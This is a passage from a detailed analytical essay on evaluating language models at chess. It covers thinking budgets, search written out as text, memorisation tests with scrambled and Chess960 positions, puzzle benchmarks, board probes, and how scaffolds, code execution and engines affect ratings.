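- chessbenchllm puts a model's earlier reasoning into the next prompt, where available, so a mistake on one move could carry over to the next.
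- Long replies may run into time-outs or length limits at the company serving the model.

GPT-5.5's legal-move rate fell from 98.0% at low effort to 96.8% at extra high effort, which is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, an evaluator could give the model the same few hundred positions at every effort setting, record how long each reply is and whether it finished, and use a rules library to check every position the model describes as it works.

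Some models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, also play decently with almost no visible thinking. In December 2025 anaguma still thought GPT-4.5, which answers without long reasoning, was the best player OpenAI had made. He said that when it played him, its position wasn't worse than his until move 50. So a model that picks good moves immediately may not need much thinking, though thinking can make up for weak initial choices.

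### How writing can be a search

Suppose a model initially estimates that move A has a 70% chance of winning and move B has a 60% chance. It could play A immediately. Or it could write out the position after A, list the opponent's replies, and notice one that cuts its chances to 20%. It then does the same for B and finds that the opponent's best reply still leaves it with a 55% chance, so it now prefers B. Chess engines use this procedure, called minimax. A model can follow it without a separate program by writing each step as text and reading that text when it writes the next step.

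Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, built a system at Google DeepMind that does this. They took a network of 2.7 billion parameters with the same design as Google's Gemini models and trained it only on text about chess and three other board games. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, having learned to make these estimates from Stockfish's evaluations. It can also write the position that follows a move. Without any search, it plays at about 2923 on a scale they tied to a rating list for engines.

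They then added search in two ways. In external search, an ordinary program builds the tree. It decides which line to extend, calls the model for the new position and the values of the moves there, updates its averages and repeats, and at the end it picks the move. Strength rose with the number of these simulations:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
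| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Starting at 100 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points. The ratings are approximate because the engine list uses fast games, in which this system would run out of time.

In internal search, the model searches without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues wrote search trees out as text and trained the model further on a data mixture that was 40% search trees. The prompt tells the model how many moves to consider at each point and how many steps ahead to look. In a single response, the model lists moves with their values, picks the most promising ones, writes the position after each, evaluates the opponent's replies, carries the results back up the tree and names its choice. In one published example, the model first ranked a move to d6 highest. After searching its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a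 capture on g6, the only winning move.

Playing strength rose as the trees got bigger and the replies longer, up to four candidate moves and two steps ahead. The model also did what the prompt told it to, producing a tree of the right shape 99.6% of the time in 5,980 positions. (In these matches, the researchers stopped a game once either side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes wandered about in winning positions without finishing.)

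The definition of raw playing strength includes internal search but excludes external search. Both use the same model to judge positions, but in external search, code chooses the final move.

This result shows that a language model can carry out a real search in its own text, but not that GPT-6 or Gemini 4 does. Schultz and colleagues' model can't hold a conversation, and it learned both its values and its search trees from engines. It also gets the next position right 99.6% of the time, even on randomly generated boards that would never come up in a real game. Errors compound, so after six half-moves a model with that accuracy still has the right position 98% of the time, while a model that updates the board correctly 90% of the time has it only 53% of the time. Once the position is wrong, the rest of the analysis no longer applies to the actual game. This could be why extra thinking helps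 some general models so much and others not at all, but that is a guess.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't establish how it chooses a move either. Kelly reports that the Gemini models' thoughts mention piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and interprets this as strategic reasoning. But a model could write the same words after it had already chosen its move. A better test would be to change one evaluation partway through the reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether its move changes.

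### Does unlimited thinking count?

One of Manifold's grandmaster markets lets a model write any amount of text. This is the natural interpretation of raw playing strength, because every judgement comes from the model, and a human player may also calculate for half an hour without cheating.

A user called IsaacKing objected in the comments on the duplicate market that the task is trivial with unlimited time, because a model could explore the entire game tree (Manifold). The model would need to know the rules and be able to follow a procedure, but it wouldn't need to understand chess.

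No model will ever write out every possible chess game, since 30 legal moves a turn and 40 moves a side give about 10^118 of them. But a smaller version of the objection is realistic. Suppose a model needs 100 tokens to write down and judge a position. At 5,000 tokens a move, o3's average in Kolasani and colleagues' games, it can look at 50 positions. With a million tokens it can look at 10,000, roughly the number of simulations that Schultz and colleagues give for AlphaZero. A model with mediocre judgement might play very well on that budget.

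I think play with longer thinking still counts as unaided play. Calculation is a large part of human chess too, and there is no principled number of tokens at which thinking stops being the model's own. But a model has a different playing strength for each thinking budget, rather than a single raw strength. People's strength also depends on how long they can think, which is why FIDE keeps separate ratings for classical, rapid and blitz games.

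### Stating the budget

The creator of the duplicate market considered limiting models to five minutes a move, or letting the grandmaster choose the clock, but saw that a company could get around any time limit by running more computation in parallel. Time also depends on how busy the servers are. Token counts are better for comparing settings of one model, though each token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. Cost allows comparisons between models, but prices change and companies set them for commercial reasons. No single measure is good enough alone, so an evaluator should report average tokens per move and cost per game, along with any time limit.

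Models with nearly equal ratings can differ enough in cost to change which one ranks higher for someone on a fixed budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, both at medium effort, are 12 points apart on chessbenchllm, a negligible difference, but Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $1.13 a game and Argon costs about 10 cents.

What happens when a model runs out of tokens also matters. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models a million tokens per puzzle, and a model that uses them all has to answer immediately at its lowest effort. Epoch AI adopted this in October 2026, after an outside audit found that several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens without answering.

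Sereda's rule in *LLMs and path autonomy* was harsher: a model that ran out of tokens had random moves played for it from then on. He bought $15 of tokens each for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and had them play two games at high effort. GPT-5.5 won the first in 39 moves, using $8 of tokens to Claude's $5. It ran out partway through the second game, which Claude won, and the match ended 1–1.

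## Do the results show chess skill or remembered positions?

Sereda's two games between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 began with the same ten moves by each side. Two club players who had studied the same opening might do that too, purely from memory. Openings and famous games appear throughout chess books, websites and databases, and probably in language models' training data, so a good early move may only be remembered.

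Memorisation isn't a problem for the rating itself, because people memorise openings too and their ratings aren't adjusted for it. It matters when someone treats a rating as evidence that a model can reason about a position it has never seen.

### How far memory can reach

Memory of exact positions runs out quickly. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) generated 50 games in which Stockfish always played one of its three best moves. They looked up every position in the Lichess Masters database, which has over 2.7 million games by players rated 2200 or higher. The share found there started high, fell fast, and was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces left on the board. Coverage rose again from about move 49, but only because they also counted every position with seven or fewer pieces, which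 endgame tables cover completely. A language model is unlikely to have learned more than a small fraction of those tables.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small model on 16 million Lichess games, so he could search them directly to check whether the model was repeating games it had seen. In a sample of 100 games the model played, every game had diverged from all the training games by move 10.

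A model that had only memorized recorded positions would therefore have no basis for choosing moves during most of a game. The models that rank above Maia-1900 must be finding decent moves in positions that nobody has recorded. But they could be doing this by playing moves that usually work in similar positions. That method can produce good play in ordinary chess, but it should fail in positions unlike any in the model's training data.

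### Familiar, offbeat and scrambled positions

Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of 500 positions to test that:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in the Masters database. They are all well-known openings.
- Offbeat positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none was in the database. They still look somewhat like openings.
- Scrambled positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The program discarded any that broke basic rules, such as one where the side that had just moved was in check.

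Each model received a position in FEN notation and had to give one move, followed by a short justification. The researchers measured centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and scored an illegal move as 1,000. For comparison, they tested a random player and Leela Chess Zero, which had two seconds a move.

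The table gives the results in the order familiar / offbeat / scrambled. The losses cover legal moves only. (For Gemini and Claude, they follow from the published overall losses and illegal-move rates.)

| Model | Legal moves (%) | Average loss on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37 / 18 / 4 | 54 / 394 / 749 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 72 / 32 | 36 / 325 / 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 97 / 79 / 35 | 26 / 292 / 537 |
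| GPT-5, moderate thinking | 100 / 100 / 88 | 9 / 70 / 186 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 99.8 / 92 / 48 | 12 / 136 / 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 98 / 83 / 28 | 13 / 318 / 392 |

Every model got worse from left to right. On familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal thinking lost about a quarter as much per legal move as the random player. On scrambled positions, GPT-5 and the two older GPT models all failed to beat the random player, even with illegal moves left out. With illegal moves counted, all three did worse than the random player on every set, except GPT-5 on the familiar one.

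Claude's score of 28% legal moves is somewhat unfair, because the researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the 500 scrambled positions, it hit that limit after it started reasoning in prose, although the prompt asked only for a formatted answer. Excluding those replies, about 46% of its moves were legal.

### Unfamiliar, or just harder?

Besides being unfamiliar, the scrambled positions had the side to move in check far more often than the familiar openings did (54% versus 0.4%). A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. GPT-5 with moderate thinking gave an illegal move in 21.9% of the scrambled positions with a check and in 0.9% of those without one. Nearly all its illegal moves in scrambled positions came from failing to notice or answer a check, which is a much narrower weakness than not knowing how the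 pieces move.

Checks don't fully explain the increase in illegal moves. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% on the offbeat set to 51.7% on the scrambled one, and every other model's rate rose too.

The quality of the legal moves is harder to interpret. A random board often has loose queens and exposed kings, so a careless move does more damage there than in a quiet opening. Leela, an engine that was not trained on human games, had an average loss of 4 on its best set and 54 on its worst, a factor of about 14. For GPT-5 with minimal thinking, the loss on scrambled positions, illegal moves included, was about 16 times its loss on familiar ones. The ratios are similar, though Leela's errors were far smaller. Leela's network learned from games that began at the normal starting position, so scrambled boards were unfamiliar to it too, and the comparison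 can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of more dangerous positions. It does show that the ratio alone is poor evidence of memorisation.

Pleiss and colleagues accept much of this. They regard the illegal moves as their stronger evidence because the rules are the same in every position. They say only that the fall in move quality is consistent with their view. They did not test people on the same positions. Human experts also rely on familiar patterns, so they would probably choose worse moves on a scrambled board, though they would rarely choose illegal ones.

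One way to hold difficulty constant is to rotate the board by 90 degrees, which changes every square name but leaves the chess the same if the position has no pawns and no castling. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a blog post on Lichess, describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that did this. GPT-5.1, without its thinking mode, changed its evaluation by about 25 pawns on average after the rotation. Kimi and DeepSeek models were the most consistent. A few positions in which the model switched between a forced mate and a level game could produce an average that large. The study also asked for evaluations, so the model's choice of move may have been more consistent. Still, difficulty can't explain the changes in evaluation, because the original and rotated positions are equally hard.

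### What thinking changes

Allowing GPT-5 a moderate amount of thinking cut its loss, with illegal moves included, by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on offbeat ones and 65% on scrambled ones. It used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position, 11,800 on an offbeat one and 17,000 on a scrambled one, so the percentage improvement per thousand tokens was 22.5, 7.2 and 3.8 respectively. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly amplifies memorisation, because each token helped less on unfamiliar positions.

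This result was almost inevitable, because harder positions need more thought, and dividing improvement by the amount of thought makes success on them look inefficient. Improvement can't exceed 100%, so even if GPT-5 had played every scrambled position perfectly with 17,000 tokens, it would have scored only 5.9. The biggest percentage gain was on offbeat positions, which are new to the model but still look like chess. This suggests that thinking does more than retrieve remembered moves.

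The finding that progress is slowing also comes from a comparison that limited GPT-5 to minimal thinking. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell 70% on familiar positions but only 11% on offbeat ones and 6% on scrambled ones. With moderate thinking, GPT-5's loss on offbeat positions was about 86% below GPT-4o's. Nearly all the leading entries on chessbenchllm use medium or high thinking effort, so the study's low-effort results are a poor guide to how well they play.

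### A tiny network that solves puzzles

Tang's 2026 study, *Generalization or Memorization?*, looks at models trained specially on chess, so its results don't measure how much GPT-6 or Gemini relies on memory. They do show that a high puzzle score can be weak evidence of chess skill.

Tang's main targets were ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained further on chess games, puzzles and websites, and C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Lichess puzzles. Their developers had presented high scores as signs that the models understood chess or could explain it. For comparison, Tang built KinGPT, a deliberately simple model with 25 million parameters that learned only from positions paired with their best moves. He trained three versions: Woodpecker on 13.3 million Lichess puzzle positions, Beaver on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself,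 and Chimera on both.

He then gave the models 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves. The puzzles contained 600 positions in all. RedPajama is the general model that ChessGPT's developers started from.

| Model | Parameters | Positions solved | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 25 million | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 25 million | 81.7% | 98.5% |
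| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 25 million | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 1.2% | 19.3% |

Chimera found the first move in 70.3% of puzzles from 20 themes. C1-4B scored 53.6% on a different sample from the same themes, according to its developers.

ChessGPT was also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Its developers reported that its accuracy on mate-in-one puzzles rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. But on Tang's puzzles, the model's score rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which is within the noise, when it was told how many moves away checkmate was.

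Tang attributes most of these scores to pattern-matching, and a network trained only on puzzles can do little else. But KinGPT did not simply remember the answers, because Tang removed every test position from its training data. It learned patterns that carry over to new puzzles of the same kind, and much of human tactical skill is pattern-matching in this sense too.

Beaver's failure is only limited evidence that learning from games doesn't teach a network to solve puzzles. Beaver had about 244 times fewer positions than Woodpecker and went over each one thousands of times, which encourages rote learning. A fair comparison would use the same number of positions from games and from puzzles.

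### Epoch AI's new puzzles

A general model may have been trained on the solutions to public puzzles, so Epoch AI makes its own. A program plays the first six moves of a game at random, then Stockfish, weakened to a randomly chosen rating, plays both sides. Full-strength Stockfish then searches the game for positions that had a single best move, which the weakened version missed. The program discards positions where the best move just captures an undefended piece or captures a piece with a less valuable one. Five games yield about one usable puzzle, and the test has 100 puzzles.

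The model gets the FEN and a budget of a million tokens, and its answer counts only if it matches Stockfish's move exactly. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was first of 55 models with 64.0%, according to Doroshenko. That score is from version 1 of the test. In October 2026, Epoch AI released version 2, which has a simpler way of marking answers and prompts models to continue if they are cut off while reasoning. Epoch AI reran every model it could and calls the new scores broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

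Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, without help:

| Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |

All the ratings are from the US Chess Federation except the Chess.com one. Each person had only 20 puzzles, so a score of 75% has a margin of about 19 points either way, which is probably why the scores don't follow the order of the ratings. The five together got about 58%. Their puzzles may have been slightly harder than the models' puzzles, since the models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on those puzzles than on the full test.

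Sol's 64% is therefore in the range of these fairly serious players, and remembered positions can't explain it, because the positions didn't exist before the test. Yet Sol's best rating on chessbenchllm is 1587 on the Lichess scale, which runs higher than over-the-board ratings, and that would make it weaker than any of the five. The thinking settings may have differed between the two tests, and there are also good reasons to expect a gap between the results.

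### Why a puzzle rating is not a playing rating

Someone solving a chess puzzle knows there is a tactic to find. In a game, a player isn't told when a knight sacrifice wins, and looking for one on every move would waste effort or lead to bad sacrifices. Epoch asks only for the best move in its prompt, but a model may well recognise the puzzle format. Puzzle positions are also chosen to be unusual. If such a position turns up once every five games, most moves in a game are made in very different positions, and a player must handle quiet ones where there is no tactic and several moves are fine.

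Each puzzle also gives the model a correct board, so misreading one puzzle doesn't affect the next, whereas in a game played from the move history, a misreading can carry over to later moves.

The largest difference between a test of separate positions and a full game is how much one mistake matters. Suppose one model blunders on 1% of its moves and another on 3%. In a test of 100 positions, the first would blunder about once and the second about three times, a gap that could easily be luck. In a 40-move game, the first has a 67% chance of avoiding a blunder (0.99^40) and the second a 30% chance (0.97^40), so the first would do much better against an opponent who punishes blunders.

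Puzzles can also understate how well a model plays. A model that misses the only winning move scores zero on the puzzle, but in a game the second-best move might still leave it in a comfortable position.

Chess websites also give puzzles ratings that are easily confused with playing ratings. Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the solver and the puzzle, and the puzzle's rating rises when someone fails to solve it. Solvers and puzzles are rated only against each other, so someone with a puzzle rating of 2000 may have a very different playing rating.

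### Rules, tactics and judgement

*ChessQA*, the test by Wen and colleagues, breaks chess knowledge into parts. It has 3,500 questions, and no model could use tools. The best of the 15 models was GPT-5 with thinking, at 79.3% overall, and *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* gives its score on each part:

| Part | Example task | GPT-5 with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | List the legal moves, or update the board after several moves | 97% |
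| Motifs | Find the pins and forks | 84% |
| Comments | Choose the right human comment out of four | 80% |
| Short tactics | Find the first move of a puzzle | 77% |
| Position judgement | Choose Stockfish's evaluation out of five | 40% |

The last task offers five evaluations to choose from: −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 hundredths of a pawn. Random guessing would score 20%. A player who always knew whether the position was equal and, if not, which side was better, but had to guess the size of the advantage, would score 60%. GPT-5 scored lower, so it often couldn't tell who was winning or treated a clear advantage as equality. In a game, this kind of weakness would show in the quiet positions that puzzles leave out.

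Most models did worst on tactics, where the average was 17.4%. Thinking made a large difference, as Pleiss and colleagues also found. GPT-5 scored only 44.0% overall without it.

The tactics questions come from Lichess's public puzzle database, so a model could have seen some of them in training. GPT-5 solved 77% of the Lichess puzzles, while no model reached 40% on Epoch AI's new puzzles a few months later. Some or all of that gap may come from difficulty rather than memory, because Wen and colleagues chose short puzzles and Epoch AI filtered out the most obvious ones. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to write new puzzles that people find exactly as hard as the public ones and compare a model's scores on both sets.

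GPT-5's mistakes included invented pieces and knights on the wrong squares. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, performance improved significantly. The FEN already contained this information, so part of the apparent weakness at chess is trouble reading the board.

### Is there a board inside the network?

In principle, a model could play from the move history alone without tracking the pieces, by learning which moves tend to follow which. To test whether networks track the pieces, *Emergent World Representations (2022)* studied a small network trained to continue games of Othello, a simpler board game. It trained a probe, a much smaller program that predicts what is on each square from the network's internal activity alone. The probe was highly accurate, although the network's training data contained no boards. *Emergent Linear Representations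 in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models (2023)* then found that a simpler, linear probe is enough if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

Karvonen did the same for chess. His larger network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character of game records, without any rules or boards. For each square, the probe multiplies the network's activity at one layer (512 numbers, A) by a table of weights (W) and turns the result into probabilities for 13 possibilities, which are the twelve kinds of piece and an empty square:

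`P = softmax(A × W)`

The best probe identified 99.6% of squares correctly in games the network hadn't seen. The same kind of probe on an untrained network got 74.7%, largely because so many squares are empty or easy to guess. Even at 99.6% accuracy per square, only about 77% of boards would be entirely correct if mistakes were independent.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Karvonen also edited the internal board. For example, when the network was about to move a pawn from c2, he subtracted the pattern for "my pawn on c2" from its activity without changing the game record. If the network uses the internal board, it should then play as if the pawn were gone. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. This is good evidence that the network chooses moves using something like a board.

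*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis (2025)* extended the Othello result to language models of several sizes, some already trained on ordinary text, and found that they predict the next move well when trained on enough games. The Othello results don't establish that a general chat model tracks the chessboard accurately. Outsiders can't probe the closed models at the top of the rankings, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 almost always failed to reconstruct the board in *ChessArena*'s test.

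### What shuffled starts would show

In Chess960, also called Fischer Random, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides. The king must start between the rooks, and the bishops must start on opposite colours, which leaves 960 arrangements, including the normal one. The shuffling makes opening theory useless, but tactics and endgames stay much the same because the pieces move as usual. If a model's rating fell sharply in Chess960, that would suggest its normal rating depended heavily on remembered openings. The model could still use remembered tactical patterns, though, and it would have to follow a less familiar castling rule.

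There seems to be no published Chess960 result for a general language model. The closest is in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025), which trained a network with 270 million parameters on over 500 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's best move. All of the network's moves were legal on ordinary positions, and 96.45% of its moves were legal on the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 starting positions. It matched Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time on ordinary positions and 22.7% of the time on the Chess960 ones.

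That drop overstates the loss of skill. Many moves are about equally good at the start of a game, so matching Stockfish's first choice is partly luck. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% on ordinary positions. With about 20 legal moves, a random choice would be in the top ten roughly half the time. In full Chess960 games, the network was weaker than engines that search, though the gap was smaller against Lichess users. It did much worse on boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice.

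Random openings also test play in unfamiliar positions, without new castling rules, but Karvonen's results suggest that they can understate a network's skill. His network won 69.6% of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish from the normal start, but 16.7% when the games began with 20 random moves. He then compared the network's internal activity in games by strong players with its activity in games by weak players, and added the difference to its activity while it played. Its win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%, while its win rate from the normal start rose only slightly, to 72.3%. One likely explanation is that the random moves resembled a weak player's, so the network continued with weak moves. Carlini's puzzles with absurd histories fit this explanation.

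An evaluator who wants to test a general model this way should therefore show it the current position without the random moves that led there. The openings should be roughly level by an engine's evaluation, and the model should play each one with both colours. A searching engine that supports Chess960 is a better reference opponent than Maia, which learned from human games and might also play worse in strange openings, hiding any drop in the model's strength.

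## What do the scaffold, code and an engine add to the score?

The scaffold, the software around the model, determines whether a prompt includes the moves that led to a position. Such choices can change a model's score a lot, even when the scaffold gives no chess advice. If the model can also run code, the score may reflect a program's play instead of the model's.

### A scaffold that gives no advice

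*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani et al.) prompts the model for each move with three commands, `get_current_board`, `get_legal_moves` and `make_move`. The prompt doesn't include the position, so the model has to call `get_current_board` to see it.

A careful model therefore sends three replies per move, or 120 in a 40-move game. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being in the wrong format, 30% of games would have no format errors (0.99^120), compared with 67% if the model only had to send the move (0.99^40). The scaffold allows three attempts per turn, so scattered errors do no harm, but a model that has misunderstood the format tends to repeat its mistake.

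In the first phase of the test, more than 50 models each played 30 games as Black against a player that picked legal moves at random. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw. Thirty-five entries, some of them versions of the same model, lost every game by failing to follow the instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku lost 27 of its 30 games by using up its ten turns on a single move, which usually means that a model kept requesting the board and the legal moves. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote about 8,200 tokens a move and also lost every game.

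The other 44 models scored above zero. The reasoning models among them won 45.4% of their games on average and lost 24.4% through instruction failures. The non-reasoning models won 0.7% and lost 71.9% that way. Only OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won every game.

A loss in this loop may have very little to do with chess skill. DeepSeek-R1 checkmated the random mover in 7 of 31 games and was never checkmated itself, but it lost 18 games through instruction failures and scored 32.3%. GPT-4 32K, a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer prompts, ranks higher with 48.5%, although it won none of its 33 games. It drew 32 by reaching the 100-move limit and was checkmated in the other. Without the instruction failures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 points from 13 games, or 77%. That may slightly overstate its strength, because it could have failed most often in positions it found difficult.

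### The rating of 758

Kolasani and colleagues then put a few of the strongest models against Dragon, the engine with adjustable levels. The table gives the percentage scores of the two models that faced the most levels. Grok 3 Mini is a small reasoning model from xAI.

| Dragon's level | Nominal rating | o3, low effort | Grok 3 Mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
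| 3 | 500 | 75.8 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2 | 38.2 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0 | – |

These results gave o3 a rating of 758, the highest in the study. The rating is shaky because Dragon's nominal rating rises by 500 points from level 1 to level 5, which should have cut o3's score from 82% to about 20%, but it fell only to 72%. By Elo's formula, o3's scores imply that levels 1 and 5 are about 100 points apart, and Grok's scores imply about 200. o3's rating would be 546 based on its level 1 result alone, and about 400 points higher based on its level 5 result alone.

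The most likely cause is that the engine's weakest levels differ less in strength than their nominal ratings do. The ten-minute limit on replies can't explain this result, because o3 at low effort never timed out in 200 games.

Time-outs did affect OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort. It timed out in 8 of 30 games against Dragon at level 2, and still timed out in 7 of 29 when allowed 20 minutes per reply. Kolasani and colleagues state that a time-out against Dragon counts as a loss, but their published results for this model seem to leave those games out. They report a score of 56.8% over 22 games at level 2. Counting the eight time-outs as losses would lower the score to 41.7%, a drop of about 106 rating points.

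### Changing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to find out how much that part matters. Kolasani and colleagues ran ablations on Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low effort, with 30 games against the random mover for each setup. These are the scores in percent:

| Setup | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
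| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt, `make_move` the only command | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn with letters instead of chess symbols | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN, with no way to get the legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Earlier moves added, `make_move` the only command | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

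With 30 games per setup, differences of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance. The 23-point gain o4-mini got from having a single command is far larger. With one command at low effort, it scored about the same as it did at high effort in the default scaffold (96.1%), where high effort cost five times as much per game as low effort. Simplifying the conversation apparently helped about as much as raising the effort from low to high.

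The simpler scaffold seems to have led to better moves. The gain didn't come from avoiding forfeits, because o4-mini at low effort never lost through an instruction failure in a larger set of 74 games with the default scaffold. It drew 41 of those games, 13 by stalemate, which usually happens in such games when a player is far ahead but fails to checkmate.

One possible reason is that a model can skip `get_current_board`, request only the legal moves, and pick one without seeing the position. Adding the earlier moves to the prompt would then help, because the model could work out the board from them. With those moves added, blunders (moves that cut the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points) fell from 11.2% of o4-mini's moves to 1.6%. The game logs could be used to test this explanation by checking how often o4-mini moved without requesting the board, and how good those moves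 were.

The drop in blunders raised o4-mini's score only from 73.3% to 76.7%, because a random opponent rarely finds the move that punishes a blunder. A good opponent would find it. The lower blunder rate raises the chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder from under 1% to 52%, so a scaffold change that makes little difference against a random opponent could matter a lot against an engine.

Removing the legal-move command lowered Grok's score sharply. o4-mini's score fell slightly, from 95.0% to 86.7%, but the difference is within the noise. The main text of *LLM CHESS* reports that o4-mini improved because it compares 86.7% with the default setup's 73.3%. The appendix explains that 95.0% is the right baseline, since the setup without the command also used FEN.

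The same scaffold change affects models differently, so no fixed correction can remove its effect. Switching to FEN raised o4-mini by about 336 rating points and Grok by about 12, if we convert their scores with Elo's formula. o4-mini led Grok by 93 points in the default setup and by 420 with FEN and no legal-move command.

### What changes when the model can run code

A model with a command line can do more than read the board. If someone has installed Stockfish on the computer, the model can start it and send it two lines:

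`position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`

`go movetime 1000`

Stockfish searches for a second and prints a line such as `bestmove b8c6`, and the model copies the move into its reply. The model has to start the program correctly and put the answer in the right place, but Stockfish selects the move.

If there's no engine, the model can write one. A basic engine needs only a rules library that lists the legal moves, a function that adds up the value of each side's pieces, and a loop that tries each move and each reply. From the position above, looking two half-moves ahead means checking fewer than 900 positions, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. In 2023, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, so it could have improved its results by writing that engine and playing its moves.

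A rating earned with a chess program depends on the program, the computer's speed and the time allowed for each move. The play will also be much steadier than the model's own, because the program keeps an exact record of where the pieces are.

Code can give a model less help than an engine does. For example, a model can use a rules library only to track the board, then choose the move itself. This is closer to using a scaffold that supplies the position than to using an engine, but it still isn't raw playing strength, which excludes all code. An evaluator should record whether the model ran code and what the code computed.

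Counting the moves an engine supplied doesn't measure how much it added to the score. Suppose a model blunders on 3% of its moves, and a program uses an engine to replace only those moves. The engine changes about one move in a 40-move game, but the share of games without a blunder rises from 30% to 100%, which could add hundreds of rating points.

### Claude and the 1995 computer

A project by Nicholas Carlini shows how strong a chess engine can be when a language model works on it. Carlini, now an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the 2023 prompt that got GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to play well. In this project, he wanted to know how well modern chess software could play on hardware from the time of Deep Blue. The computer had a 200 MHz Pentium Pro and 64 MB of memory, which Hackaday's *Pitting A Modern Chess Engine On A Pentium PC* (2026) calls a rather nice system for about 1995.

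Carlini started with two existing engines, Stockfish and Crafty, an engine from 1996. He had Claude modify both. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* gives approximate ratings on the old computer, by the time allowed for each move:

| Engine | 1 second | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, original | 2000 | 2400 | – |
| Crafty, after Claude's changes | – | 3000 | – |
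| Stockfish, adapted to the computer | 2500 | 3000 | – |
| Stockfish, after further optimisation | 2850 | 3100 | almost 3200 |

Claude added features from modern engines to Crafty. For Stockfish, it first had to replace 64-bit arithmetic with 32-bit and fit the program into the small memory. Hackaday reports that Carlini and Claude also tried different compiler settings and algorithms.

No Claude model comes near these ratings when it chooses the moves itself. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867 on chessbenchllm, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost to a 1900-rated human in 30 moves. Fable's rating is well over 1,000 points below those of the modified engines, though this gap is approximate because the ratings come from different pools.

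Speed accounts for much of the gap. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which doesn't test language models, reports that an older version of Stockfish examines about 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and about 71 million on a desktop processor from 2021. In ten seconds, even the Pentium examines about 62,000 positions, while a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens a move might examine 50.

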